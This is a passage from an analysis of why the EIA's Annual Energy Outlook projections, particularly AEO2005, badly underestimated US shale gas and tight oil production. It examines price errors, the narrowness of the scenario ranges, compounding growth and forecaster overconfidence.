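The AEO2012 error is the hardest to excuse. By then EIA had roughly doubled its projection of shale gas, and companies were already using the same method to produce oil in the Bakken and the Eagle Ford. Yet EIA projected that oil production would grow only about 2% a year, and within three years its projection was 35% too low. Over the next two editions it raised its projection for 2019 by 45%.

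EIA had no reason to expect this from its past errors. AEO2005 projected too much oil production for every year from 2004 to 2011, by as much as 23% in 2008. Someone who checked its projections in early 2012 would have concluded that EIA was too optimistic about oil. But the projection for 2012 was too low, and by 2014 it was 36% too low.

Tight oil was also still a small part of US crude production. North Dakota produced 360,000 barrels a day in mid-2011, about 6% of the national total, which was similar to shale's share of US gas production in late 2006. In both cases forecasters could see that a new source was growing quickly, but it had not yet changed national production much.

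### How much of the error came from the oil price

EIA also made a large error on the price of oil, which it enters into the model as an assumption. In AEO2005 it projected that refiners would pay about $30 for a barrel of imported oil in 2011, but they paid $103. Higher prices encourage drilling, so the price error could in principle explain much of the production error.

Other forecasters had made the same mistake. Dittmar's *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016) reports that the International Energy Agency assumed in 2001 that oil would stay below $30 until 2020. According to EIA's *World Oil Price Case*, the AEO2005 figure reflected an expectation that OPEC, the group of large oil-exporting countries, would keep the price at $27 to $30 in 2003 dollars, partly because higher prices would encourage other producers to develop new technology. Prices did later rise, and US producers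 responded much as EIA had described.

EIA ran two higher-price cases, in which oil reached $39 and $48 a barrel in 2025. It wrote that the price cases were not meant to cover all possible outcomes, and that the $48 case was outside the range of experience its model represented best. By 2011 the actual price was about $87 in the same dollars.

The $39 case gives a rough measure of how production responded to price in the model. Projected US output in 2025 was 5.2 million barrels a day in this case and 4.7 million in the Reference case, where oil cost $30. Suppose that output follows

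*Q*₂ / *Q*₁ = (*P*₂ / *P*₁)^*ε*,

where *Q* is output, *P* is the price and *ε* is the elasticity, or how strongly output responds to price. The two cases give an *ε* of about 0.39. Between 2010 and 2019 imported oil cost $72 a barrel on average, 2.1 times the average AEO2005 projection of $34. Entering that ratio raises the projection for 2019 by about a third, from 1,916 to 2,560 million barrels. Actual production was 4,471 million, so on this estimate the price error explains about a quarter of the production error. Even if the price had stayed as far above the projection as it was in 2011, the formula gives only about 3,100 million barrels, which would explain less than half.

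This calculation stretches a response to a 30% price increase to cover much larger ones. It is also limited to the kinds of oil in the model, which included almost no tight oil. Later editions provide a better test, because in some of them EIA projected the price well:

| Edition | Year | Error in import price | Error in crude production |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2005 | 2011 | −71% | +5% |
| AEO2006 | 2018 | +1% | −48% |
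| AEO2011 | 2014 | +2% | −34% |
| AEO2012 | 2015 | +165% | −35% |
| AEO2016 | 2018 | +2% | −18% |

AEO2006 is a weaker test than it looks because EIA projected the 2018 oil price almost exactly but missed the years of $100 oil in between, when companies drilled many of the early tight oil wells. AEO2011 avoids this problem, since its projected prices for 2011 to 2014 were never more than 20% too low. In AEO2012, EIA projected prices that were too high in every year from 2012 onwards, which should have led it to overestimate production, but it underestimated production by a third.

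High prices were still important to the boom. Bui estimates that shale oil needs a price of $40 to $70 a barrel to be profitable. If oil had stayed near $30, few companies would have drilled for tight oil, and EIA's projections of falling production might have stayed accurate for much longer. So the price error helps explain why EIA in 2005 didn't foresee the boom, but not why it kept underestimating production after it had raised its price projections.

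### The price collapse of 2014 to 2016

The average price of imported oil fell from $98 a barrel in 2013 to $46 in 2015 and $39 in 2016. World supply had grown faster than demand, partly because of US tight oil, and in November 2014 OPEC decided not to cut production to support the price.

Many people expected this to end the boom, since tight oil was expensive and companies had to keep drilling to replace wells that declined quickly. EOG argued that its wells could make money even at $30 a barrel. A sceptical commentator published by Click2Houston (2016) replied that the company had already identified most of its best areas and drilled many of its best sites. The commentator also doubted that well costs could fall much further and noted that operating costs had hardly fallen.

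Dittmar, a physicist at ETH Zurich, published a more moderate forecast in January 2016. For conventional oil, he used a standard pattern he had found in Western Europe, Mexico and Indonesia, in which production levels off, then falls by 3% a year for five years and by 6% a year after that. He expected US tight oil to grow to 4.5 million barrels a day by 2020 and then stay there. Together with 3.7 million of conventional oil, that made a total of 8.2 million. Actual production in 2020 was 11.3 million barrels a day, even though the pandemic had reduced demand.

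The fall in production was small and short. According to EIA, US output dropped 6% between 2015 and 2016, then rose 38% by 2019. Companies produced 41% more oil in 2019 than in 2014, although the price was 35% lower.

Producers managed this mainly by making wells cheaper and more productive. Bui compares their approach to mass manufacturing. They used standard designs, drilled many wells from one site and repeated the same steps with small improvements. Drilling times fell from months to weeks, and the cost of a well halved over about a decade. Longer horizontal sections cost more in total but less per foot.

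Some of the savings were probably temporary. When prices fall, companies drill only their best sites, and drilling contractors charge less because they have too little work. But production kept growing for three years after 2016, at prices that never averaged more than $61 a barrel. Temporary savings alone are unlikely to explain that growth.

EIA also expected the low prices to hold down production more than they did. AEO2015 projected production of 3,861 million barrels for 2019. A year later EIA cut the figure to 3,352 million, which made the projection less accurate. Its price projections for 2016 to 2018 were within 3% of actual prices, so it mainly underestimated how much companies could produce at those prices.

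Some forecasters still expected an early end to the boom after production had recovered. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative oil production from fracturing, using data up to 2018. Annual production peaks at the midpoint of such a curve, which he put in early 2021, give or take a year and a half. He projected that total US oil production would fall to 2,900 million barrels in 2025, 42% below the actual figure.

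### What the collapse cost investors

Production recovered, but many investors in the earlier wells did not get their money back. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose a company pays $7 million for a well that will produce 200,000 barrels, and royalties and running costs come to $15 a barrel. If we ignore interest, the well breaks even at $50 a barrel.

- **At $90**, the company earns $15 million after running costs and makes a profit of $8 million.
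- **At $40**, it earns $5 million and loses $2 million. It still keeps the well open, because each barrel brings in $25 more than it costs to produce.
- **If the cost of a new well halves**, the new well breaks even at $32.50. Drilling is profitable again at $40, but the company has still lost $2 million on the old well.

At the average import price, the value of US crude production fell from about $285 billion in 2014 to $126 billion in 2016, even though companies produced 2% more oil. Modis finds that oil from fractured wells overtook other US oil at the end of 2015, so roughly half of the $159 billion drop, or about $80 billion a year, fell on those wells. This lost revenue does not measure investors' losses, because companies also spent less on drilling and some had sold their oil in advance at higher prices.

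How badly a company suffered depended largely on its debts. EOG had raised $1.5 billion in less than a year by issuing shares and selling old gas fields, according to Birger. Papa didn't want debt to exceed 30% of the company's capital, though some analysts would have preferred it to borrow more. Many companies that had borrowed more went bankrupt after the price fell.

The commentary on Click2Houston alleged that companies used very large fracturing jobs to increase a well's initial flow, which let them publish higher estimates of its total output and satisfy the terms of their loans. The commentator was too pessimistic about costs, which is a reason to treat the allegation with some caution.

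### From net importer to net exporter

In 2005 the United States imported 4,580 million barrels more petroleum than it exported. In AEO2005, EIA projected that net imports would rise to 6,125 million barrels in 2019, or 16.8 million a day. Actual net imports in 2019 were 244 million barrels, or 0.7 million a day.

Tight oil was not the only reason. Net imports are roughly what remains of consumption after subtracting domestic crude oil and other domestic supplies, such as propane and other liquids from gas wells, ethanol, and the volume that refineries gain when they process crude. The figures from EIA for 2019 can be split up as follows, in millions of barrels, with other supply calculated as the remainder:

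| | AEO2005 | Actual | Effect on net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 9,491 | 7,498 | −1,993 |
| Crude oil production | 1,916 | 4,471 | −2,555 |
| Other supply | 1,450 | 2,783 | −1,333 |
| Net imports | 6,125 | 244 | −5,881 |

Errors in projected crude production account for 43% of the error in net imports, and errors in projected consumption account for 34%. Americans used less oil than EIA had projected partly because the economy grew by 2.0% a year between 2004 and 2019 instead of the projected 3.2%. In its 2025 retrospective, EIA also points to later fuel economy standards. Shale gas contributed to the remaining 23%, because many gas wells also produce liquids.

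The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in late 2019. It still imported more crude oil than it exported, but its exports of refined products and other liquids more than made up the difference. In every Reference case from AEO1998 to AEO2018, EIA had projected that the country would remain a net importer through 2020. In AEO2018, less than two years before the change, EIA projected net imports of 849 million barrels for 2020. It first projected net exports for that year in AEO2019, at 168 million barrels. Actual net exports in 2020 were 232 million barrels.

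## 2025 and 2026: which ranges the outcome broke

AEO2005's projections ran to 2025, so those for that year can now be tested. The outcome was far outside the range of EIA's cases for gas production, LNG trade, the gas price, crude oil production and petroleum imports. But the oil price was inside its range, and gas consumption was fairly close to the Reference case. The boom therefore didn't break every range in AEO2005, and the claim that it did is even less accurate for some other editions.

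### The AEO2005 scorecard

The table compares the AEO2005 cases with what happened in 2025. It also gives the outside forecasts that EIA collected at the time, mostly from consultancies and Deutsche Bank.

| 2025 | Lowest case | Reference case | Highest case | Other forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry gas production (Tcf) | 19.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 to 24.7 | 18.8 to 24.1 | 39.1 |
| Net LNG imports (Tcf) | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 to 8.3 | about −5.5 |
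| Gas price (2003 dollars per thousand cubic feet) | 4.35 | 4.79 | 6.29 | 3.66 to 5.78 | about 2.10 |
| Crude oil production (million barrels a day) | 4.5 | 4.7 | about 5.6 | 4.0 to 4.8 | 13.7 |
| Net petroleum imports (million barrels a day) | about 14 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 19.2 to 21.3 | below zero |
| Oil price (2003 dollars per barrel) | 21 | 30 | 48 | 24 to 35 | about 40 |

Some of these figures need explaining:

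- **Gas production.** The outcome is the 107 Bcf/d that EIA (2026) gives for 2025, and EIA's *Domestic and international demand drive natural gas production growth* (2026) shows that this series is for dry gas, like the projection. In its most productive case, EIA projected 22.5 Tcf from the lower 48 states. Alaska would have added between 0.3 Tcf without a pipeline and 2.2 Tcf with one.
- **Gas price.** The average price at Henry Hub in 2025 was $3.53 per million Btu, according to EIA. In AEO2005, EIA assumed that prices in general would rise by 71% between 2003 and 2025, which was close to what happened. Dividing by 1.71 and allowing for the heat content of gas gives about $2.10. Gas usually costs a little less at the well than at the hub, so the true miss was slightly larger.
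- **Crude oil.** The 13.7 million barrels a day comes from EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). An earlier EIA release gave 13.6 million.
- **The $48 oil case.** The figures of 5.6 million barrels a day for production and 14 million for imports are estimates. They extend the response to higher prices that EIA projected in its $39 case.

The table leaves out the cases with faster and slower economic growth, which raised or lowered total US energy use in 2025 by about 6%. These cases could not have changed the result. Even if gas consumption had risen by 6% and US wells had supplied all the extra gas, production would have been less than 24 Tcf.

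The outcomes were also far outside the ranges. Gas production was more than 14 Tcf above the highest case, while the highest and lowest cases were less than 6 Tcf apart. Crude production was about 8 million barrels a day above a range about 1 million barrels a day wide.

### The technology cases

EIA's rapid and slow technology cases came closest to testing for something like the shale boom. As described earlier, EIA raised or lowered its parameters for technical progress by 50%. These are the results for 2025:

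| 2025 | Slow technology | Reference | Rapid technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas production, lower 48 (Tcf) | 17.4 | 19.6 | 22.5 |
| Unconventional part of this (Tcf) | 7.1 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Gas price (2003 dollars per thousand cubic feet) | 5.18 | 4.79 | 4.35 |
| Net LNG imports (Tcf) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| LNG as a share of US gas supply | 24% | 21% | 17% |
| Crude production, lower 48 (million barrels a day) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

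A 50% change in the pace of progress moved the gas price by only 9% in one direction and 8% in the other, partly because other sources of gas offset some of the effect. In the model's rapid case, wells in the lower 48 states produced 2.9 Tcf more than in the Reference case. This made gas cheaper and the Alaska pipeline and new LNG terminals less profitable, so companies built them later. Americans also used more gas. In the slow case, companies built the pipeline and some terminals earlier, which limited the price increase.

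EIA correctly expected technology to matter most for unconventional gas, because it saw more room for improvement there than in conventional fields. But it badly underestimated how much gas those sources would supply. Even in the rapid case, EIA projected only 11.0 Tcf from all unconventional sources in 2025, while shale alone supplied more than 15 Tcf by 2015.

The technology cases made even less difference to oil. Faster progress added about 0.4 billion barrels, or 2%, to projected onshore production in the lower 48 states from 2004 to 2025. In 2019 alone, companies produced about 2.6 billion barrels more than EIA had projected in the Reference case.

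### The restricted supply case

EIA also ran a case in which new gas supplies failed to arrive. It assumed no Alaska pipeline, no new LNG terminals except Energy Bridge, and technology improving at half its historical rate. In this case, consumption peaked at 26.0 Tcf in 2014 and fell to 24.5 Tcf in 2025, while the price rose to $6.29. Gas supplied only 14% of electricity in 2025.

EIA had done a similar exercise for the previous edition, AEO2004, restricting Alaskan gas, LNG and unconventional gas one at a time and then all together. With all three restricted, the projected price in 2025 was $1.21 higher than in the Reference case and projected consumption was 4.5 Tcf lower.

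These cases were useful to anyone worried about a shortage, a reasonable worry at the time. In the Oil & Gas Journal, Martin called the restricted supply case an unlikely "worst case" but noted that public opposition could stop the pipeline or the terminals.

One of the assumptions was correct, since nobody had built the Alaska pipeline by 2025. Losing the pipeline accounted for about 70% of the fall in US gas production in the restricted case, but actual shale production was many times the pipeline's expected contribution.

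### The oil price cases

The oil price is the only variable in the scorecard whose outcome was inside the range. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, and the main US benchmark averaged $65. In 2003 dollars, those averages are about $38 to $40, close to the $39 in one of EIA's two high-price cases.

This makes the $39 case a useful test of the model, because a wrong 2025 price can't explain the model's errors for that year. In the $39 case, EIA projected 2025 crude production of 5.2 million barrels a day and net petroleum imports of 16.5 million. Actual production was more than two and a half times as high, and the United States was a net exporter. Most of the extra oil in the $39 case came from offshore fields. EIA wrote that much of the remaining oil would be uneconomical to develop "even with much higher oil prices".

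As with AEO2006, the test is imperfect because the projected oil price matches the actual price only at the end. In the $39 case, oil cost about $34 until 2015, so the case left out the years of $100 oil.

The year chosen also affects whether an outcome falls inside the forecast range. The oil price was inside it in 2025 but far above the highest case in the early 2010s.

### What AEO2005 got roughly right

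Among the main gas projections, those for consumption were the most accurate, as they had been for 2020. Production plus net imports, ignoring changes in storage, gives 2025 consumption of about 33.3 Tcf. EIA had projected 30.7 Tcf, about 8% too low. The consultancy Energy Ventures Analysis had projected 33.6 Tcf, within 1% of the outcome, but it expected imports to supply 12 Tcf of that.

EIA's accuracy came partly from errors that offset one another. The economy grew more slowly than even the 2.5% a year in EIA's low growth case, which should have reduced gas consumption. But gas was also much cheaper than EIA had projected, and power companies used far more of it. In 2025 gas supplied 40% of US electricity and coal 17%, compared with the 24% and 50% that EIA had projected in AEO2005.

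EIA also seems to have been about right on offshore oil. It projected that the Gulf of Mexico, which it now calls the Gulf of America, would produce 2.0 million barrels a day in 2025. Its recent growth figures imply that production was roughly at that level in the first half of the year.

The error in projected crude production was therefore almost entirely onshore. AEO2005 projected that onshore wells in the lower 48 states would produce 2.1 million barrels a day in 2025, but they produced about 11 million. The Permian Basin alone produced about 6.6 million, more than the 4.7 million that EIA had projected for the whole country.

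### What other forecasters expected

The outside forecasts in AEO2005 covered a wider range than EIA's own cases for some variables, including LNG imports. EIA took the differences between the gas forecasts as a sign of how uncertain the market was. But the actual figures for 2025 were outside this wider range too:

| 2025 forecast | Gas production (Tcf) | Net imports (Tcf) | Gas price (2003 dollars) |
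|---|---|---|---|
| Altos Partners | 24.1 | 5.2 | 5.78 |
| Strategic Energy & Economic Research | 22.0 | 7.8 | 4.26 |
| Energy Ventures Analysis | 21.5 | 12.0 | 3.98 |
| Global Insight | 20.4 | 8.5 | 3.96 |
| Deutsche Bank | 18.8 | 8.2 | 3.66 |
| Outcome | 39.1 | −5.7 | about 2.10 |

Forecasters who projected more production also projected higher prices. Altos had the highest projections for both, and Deutsche Bank had the lowest. We would expect this if forecasters mainly disagreed about how much companies would drill at different prices.

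Production turned out very high and the price very low, a combination that requires gas to become much cheaper to produce. Of the projections discussed here, only EIA's rapid technology case moved clearly in that direction, with more production and a lower price than in the Reference case, but it projected less than a fifth of the actual increase in production.

### How the result changes with the year and the edition

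AEO2005 was accurate for gas production in the first few years. The projections for 2008, 2016 and 2018 in this table are read off a straight line between the years that EIA published in its summary:

| Year | AEO2005 dry gas production (Tcf) | Actual (Tcf) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 20.1 | 20.2 | less than 1% |
| 2016 | about 21.1 | 26.7 | −21% |
| 2018 | about 21.5 | 30.6 | −30% |
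| 2020 | 21.9 | 33.5 | −35% |
| 2025 | 21.8 | 39.1 | −44% |

In early 2009, the projection looked almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because gas production had fallen to 18.1 Tcf in 2005 before shale gas brought it back up. The error for crude oil changed sign after 2011 and reached −65% in 2025.

A projection's error depends on the edition as much as on the year. AEO2001 projected too much gas production for 2005 and too little for 2020, so actual production must have crossed its projections between those years. A straight line between its 2005 and 2020 projections gives 26.8 Tcf for 2016, almost exactly what companies produced.

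That was a coincidence, because EIA had not expected the growth to come from shale. Still, a company that kept using AEO2001 would have had a better estimate of 2020 gas production than one that used AEO2005.

All three editions' LNG projections for 2025 missed in the same direction. Exports were about 5.5 Tcf, and the projections were off by 10.3 Tcf in AEO2004, 11.9 Tcf in AEO2005 and 9.6 Tcf in AEO2006.

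Averages over many editions don't show these differences. In EIA's *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*, the average error for dry gas production was 11.3%, about a quarter of the AEO2005 error for 2025, and 39% of the projections were too high. For crude oil, the average error was 19.4%, and 32% of projections were too high.

### EIA's review of its side cases

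Until recently, EIA's reviews covered only the Reference case, so they couldn't show whether the outcome fell within the range of the side cases. The *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025*, published in March 2026, compares side cases with outcomes as well. EIA also released a data file with selected results from most AEO cases since 2005.

The review found that gas production had grown faster than projected in nearly all cases since the late 2000s. In some years it exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes that companies can produce much more oil and gas than EIA expects. This is good evidence that the gas ranges were too narrow even after the boom had begun.

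The result for oil was more mixed. EIA concluded that the High and Low Oil and Gas Supply cases "generally bounded actual outcomes", but that even the more optimistic projections had underestimated how fast production would rise and net imports would fall.

The two statements can both be true if the range held in most comparisons but failed during the years of fastest growth. Comparisons from different editions also differ in difficulty, since a case from 2018 can contain the outcome for 2020 much more easily than a case from 2005 can contain the outcome for 2025.

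The retrospective contradicts the broader claim that the boom was always outside EIA's ranges, although AEO2005's oil range did miss by millions of barrels a day. For oil, the range between the low and high supply cases in later editions often contained the outcome, usually near the top.

The review also found that side cases made little difference to projected prices before 2030. The price ranges were therefore narrow for most of the years that EIA could check, and actual gas prices were generally lower than projected.

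Other projections were more accurate. Electricity prices stayed close to the Reference case or slightly below it through 2025, because cheap gas and cheaper renewable power offset higher spending on equipment and regulation. Nuclear generation was also close to the projections. But coal use fell faster than in most cases, while wind and solar power grew faster than in the Reference case.

### Would ranges based on past errors have contained the boom?

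Forecasters can also base a range on past errors, using standard deviations like those EIA calculated in its 2022 retrospective. Kaack, Apt, Morgan and McSharry, whose method EIA followed, tested this approach on EIA's projections in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017). They found that a simple bell curve based on past errors described the uncertainty better than the AEO's own cases did.

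Let *P* be a new projection and *s* the standard deviation of past errors in projections made equally far ahead. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a 90% interval runs from *P* × (1 − 1.64*s*) to *P* × (1 + 1.64*s*).

Prices need a different formula because they can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. The forecaster uses the logarithms of the errors, and the interval runs from *P* × e^(−1.64*s*) to *P* × e^(1.64*s*).

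EIA was already comparing its old projections with outcomes before 2017, in reports such as its *Annual Energy Outlook Evaluation, 2005* (2005). The record for gas production went back to the early 1980s. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, the 1986 edition of the Outlook projected production of 16.1 Tcf in 2000, but companies produced 19.2 Tcf, or 19% more. Production in 2005 was 16% lower than the 1999 edition had projected.

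These were large errors by the standards of the time. Suppose a forecaster had generously treated 19% as one standard deviation. The 90% interval for gas production in 2025 would then run from about 15.0 to 28.6 Tcf. AEO2005 looked 20 years ahead rather than 14, and widening the interval to account for that would raise its upper end to about 30 Tcf.

Actual production was 39.1 Tcf, which was 79%, or more than four of these standard deviations, above the projection. Even a generous interval would not have included that figure. Correcting for EIA's recent overestimates would have moved the whole interval down, further from actual production.

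The same rule gives different results for other editions. Applying an interval of plus or minus 31% to each Reference case projection for 2020 gives the following:

| Editions | Projected gas production in 2020 (Tcf) | Does the interval contain the actual 33.5 Tcf? |
|---|---|---|
| AEO1999 to AEO2002 | 26.4 to 29.0 | Yes |
| AEO2003 to AEO2012 | 19.6 to 25.1 | No |
| AEO2013 to AEO2018 | 26.6 to 32.7 | Yes |

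The outcome falls outside the interval for ten editions in a row. These failures are not independent, because every edition in that period missed the same growth in shale gas. The interval is also too wide for the later editions, which forecast only a few years ahead. With a narrower interval, AEO2013 might have failed as well.

A range based on past forecast errors would also have missed actual crude oil production. The average error of 19.4% includes much of the tight oil boom, so a forecaster in 2005 could not have known it. Even with that figure, if errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 24%, and a 90% interval around the AEO2005 projection reaches only about 6.6 million barrels a day, less than half of actual production.

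This method helps most with gas prices. EIA's average error for the price of gas to power companies was 46.9%, or very roughly a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms. The interval around the AEO2005 price of $4.79 would run from about $2.10 to $10.90, which would put the actual price right at the lower end. This calculation also uses errors from the boom itself, but it shows how narrow EIA's range of $4.35 to $5.18 in the technology cases was.

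An interval that missed the outcome could still have helped someone planning an LNG terminal in 2005. At its upper end, the United States would have produced about 29 Tcf of gas and consumed about 31 Tcf. Pipeline imports from Canada could have filled most of that gap. The planner would have seen a realistic chance that the country would need very little LNG, but not a realistic chance that it would become a large exporter.

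### Production and exports in 2026

The gap between the old projections and reality is still growing. In its October 2026 short-term outlook, EIA forecast the following:

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil production (million barrels a day) | 13.7 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| LNG exports (Bcf/d) | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Gas price at Henry Hub (dollars per million Btu) | 3.53 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
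| Brent crude oil price (dollars per barrel) | 69 | 96 | 84 |

At 18 Bcf/d, the United States would export about 6.6 Tcf of LNG in 2026, slightly more than the 6.4 Tcf that EIA had once expected it to import in 2025.

Oil prices rose sharply in 2026 because of attacks on tankers and oil facilities in the Middle East and disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. Brent averaged $114 a barrel in September. The forecast average for 2026 is $96, or about $55 in 2003 dollars, which is above the highest price in any AEO2005 case. If that forecast holds, the oil price will have left the range one year after the projection ended.

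The higher price has so far had only a modest effect on US production, which was 2% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. EIA reports that oil executives put the average break-even price at $63 to $69 a barrel in the two main parts of the Permian, close to the 2025 price. Production growth there has picked up since prices rose.

EIA's supply cases are much broader than they were in 2005. In AEO2026, EIA still raises and lowers the pace of technical progress by 50%, but it also raises and lowers by 50% the oil and gas that each shale or tight oil well produces and the undiscovered resources in Alaska and offshore. If output per well improved by 2% a year in the central case, a 50% faster pace alone would put it about 22% above that case after 20 years. Starting with wells that are 50% more productive as well would put it about 82% above.

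In most AEO2026 cases, gas production in 2050 is between 133 and 151 Bcf/d, or about 49 to 55 Tcf a year. The lower figure is 24% above 2025 production, so a long decline of the kind David Hughes predicted would be well below that range.

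## Why the ranges were too narrow, and whether the boom was foreseeable

In the mid-2000s EIA usually ran more than 30 alternative cases for each edition of the Outlook, according to its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation 2005* (2005). Yet US gas production in 2025 was more than 14 Tcf above the highest case in AEO2005. Four explanations each fit part of the evidence: the boom may have come from something outside the model, small errors in growth rates may have compounded, EIA may have designed its cases in a way that could not produce a boom, or forecasters may have given too much weight to a different future because it was easy to imagine.

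### Something outside the model

Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, uses the term "black swan" for a rare event with very large effects that people can explain only afterwards. For a forecaster, the idea amounts to

*y* = *f*(*X*) + *ε* + *z*,

where *y* is the outcome, such as gas production, and *X* stands for the factors in the model. *ε* is ordinary error, whose size the forecaster can estimate from experience, and *z* is the effect of everything the forecaster left out. While *z* stays near zero the forecasts look good, and past errors give no hint of how large it could become.

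Shale gas had very large effects, and almost nobody predicted its scale, although EIA's model included it. EIA's *Impact of Unconventional Gas Technology in the Annual Energy Outlook 2000* describes a part of the model that calculated, one producing area at a time, whether gas from coal seams, tight sandstone and shale would be profitable. EIA projected that production from these sources would grow over two decades to about 7.5 Tcf a year, or 28% of the US total. In 1993, it had already written that coal beds and very tight rock might hold very large quantities of gas, but that nobody knew how much or what it would cost to extract.

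EIA's model included shale, but with numbers that turned out far too low. It left out the combination of cheap fracturing and horizontal wells, which could fairly be counted as part of *z* in the 1990s. But Devon's results in the Barnett became public in 2003, and forecasters can add a factor to their models once they have seen it. EIA's gas projections for 2020 were still too low in every edition up to AEO2018, and it also missed the growth of tight oil. "Black swan" is a reasonable description of what EIA faced in 2000, but it was no longer a good one by 2012.

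### Small errors that compound

A forecast can also fail badly even when the forecaster has overlooked no relevant factor. Energy analysts have called this a "dying swan". Someone who predicts each evening that a sick old swan will survive the next day will be right every time but one, and the swan's death will surprise nobody. The forecaster knew the swan might die but could not tell when.

A simple version of the mathematics is

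*y* = ((*X* + *ε*) / *h*)^*n*,

where *h* is a threshold and *n* is a large number. Take *n* = 100, which exaggerates the effect. If *X* is 1% below the threshold, *y* is 0.37, and if it is 1% above, *y* is 2.7. A difference of 2% in *X* changes the outcome sevenfold. Far below the threshold *y* is practically zero, and the forecast is easy.

For a shale well, *X* is the price of gas and *h* is the break-even price. In the earlier example of a Barnett well, the switch from gel to water cut the break-even price from $2.18 to $1.53 when gas sold for about $2. That 30% reduction made an unprofitable well profitable. Profitable drilling also led to more drilling, because companies used the results of each well to make the next one cheaper or more productive.

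Production that feeds on itself grows by a percentage each year, and small differences in the percentage add up. AEO2004 projected about 1 Tcf of shale gas in 2015, and companies produced more than 15 Tcf. EIA's figures of 0.39 Tcf for 2000 and 17% yearly growth imply that output in 2004 was about 0.7 Tcf. The growth rate *g* that leads from there to a given output in 2015 solves

0.7 × (1 + *g*)^11 = output in 2015.

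| Yearly growth from 2004 | Shale gas in 2015 (Tcf) |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1.0 |
| 17% | 3.9 |
| 27% | 9.7 |
| 32% | 14.8 |
| 37% | 22.3 |

EIA's projection implied growth of about 3% a year, but actual growth was about 32% a year. Even a forecaster who came close, expecting 27% or 37%, would have missed the 2015 figure by 5 Tcf or more, so nobody could have expected to get it right.

But compounding is an excuse for only part of the miss. Shale gas production was already growing by 17% a year, and at that pace it would have reached 3.9 Tcf in 2015, about four times EIA's projection. Actual production was about four times that 3.9 Tcf. In proportional terms, half of the error came from assuming that the existing growth would almost stop, and half came from the later acceleration, which was hard to foresee.

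It was reasonable to expect growth to slow, because fast growth usually does. Shale gas production grew by 48% a year from 2006 to 2010, and extending that rate would have given a projection of about 35 Tcf for 2015, more than twice the actual figure. But forecasters were too confident in treating the slowdown as close to certain.

EIA already modelled this kind of feedback for some technologies. Its 2005 evaluation describes "learning-by-doing" for new power plants and energy-using equipment, but does not mention drilling. In the oil and gas cases, analysts set the pace of progress themselves and then varied it, so a drilling boom in the model probably did little to make later wells cheaper.

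### How EIA designs its cases

Most of EIA's supply cases raise or lower an existing estimate by a percentage. This works for a large, familiar resource but fails for a new one. In 2002 the USGS estimated that the Marcellus held 1.9 Tcf of recoverable gas. Raising that by 50% gives less than 3 Tcf, but EIA used 141 Tcf ten years later. To model a shale boom in 2005, analysts would have had to add something new, such as the assumption that several other shales would perform as well as the Barnett.

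Changing one assumption at a time also makes ranges too narrow. EIA multiplies five terms, such as the output of each well, to estimate a shale's resources. Suppose that the typical error in each term is a factor of 1.5, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve in logarithms. Logarithms of multiplied terms add up, so the typical error in the result is

e^(√5 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.5.

There is then a 5% chance that the true figure is more than 4.4 times the estimate. A case that raises only output per well by 50% covers a small part of that uncertainty, and running 30 such cases adds little if each changes a different term.

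EIA had good reason to use a wide range for gas. Its 2005 evaluation found that errors had generally been larger for gas than for any other fuel. It also found that earlier editions had mostly assumed much slower technical progress than occurred, while more recent ones had projected too much gas consumption. EIA had therefore erred in both directions within about 20 years.

EIA's method has changed less than the size of its ranges. In AEO2026, EIA still builds its high supply case by raising existing estimates 50%. The central case assumes "evolutionary" technology. Innovations might open up undiscovered resources, but EIA does not typically include them because they are "not yet known". EIA notes that resource estimates have generally risen as companies brought more shale and tight oil formations into production, though it warns that good results in one part of a formation may not hold elsewhere.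 The high and low cases still change the estimates by equal percentages, despite that upward history.

A 50% change matters far more now than it did in 2005 because shale and tight oil now supply most US production. A resource that produces almost nothing today would still produce almost nothing in the high case.

EIA treats electricity demand differently in the same edition, changing the shape of the growth as well as its size. In the central case, the number of AI servers in data centers grows exponentially until 2040 and more slowly afterwards. In the High Electricity Demand case, it keeps growing exponentially. AI servers make up 60% of all data center servers in 2050, compared with 30% in the central case, and servers of all kinds use 1,440 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, compared with 800.

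A similar case in AEO2005 might have let shale gas keep growing by 17% a year, to about 19 Tcf in 2025. With all other production as in the Reference case, the total would have been almost 40 Tcf, close to the actual 39.1 Tcf. The close match is a coincidence, since shale gas grew faster than 17% at first and more slowly later, and so much gas would have lowered prices and other production in the model. Still, EIA could have produced a range that contained the outcome by running a case in which a recent trend continued, without foreseeing any new drilling technology.

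### Overconfidence and detailed storylines

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow even when they estimate without a model. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop, summarises laboratory studies in which people estimated quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges between 5% and 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%.

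Scientists also publish ranges that are too narrow in their own fields. The climate researcher Klaus Keller, as reported by NASA Earth Observatory, pointed out that for about a decade from 1955, the range physicists published for the electron's mass excluded the value they accept today. Keller and his colleagues also made probabilistic projections of carbon dioxide emissions that extended far beyond the range of earlier published scenarios.

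Granger Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, argues that detailed scenarios make overconfidence worse. He developed the argument with David Keith in a 2008 article on energy and emissions projections. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more probable. The detail also makes it harder to think of other ways the same outcome, or a different one, could come about.

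Probability works the other way. For any two events,

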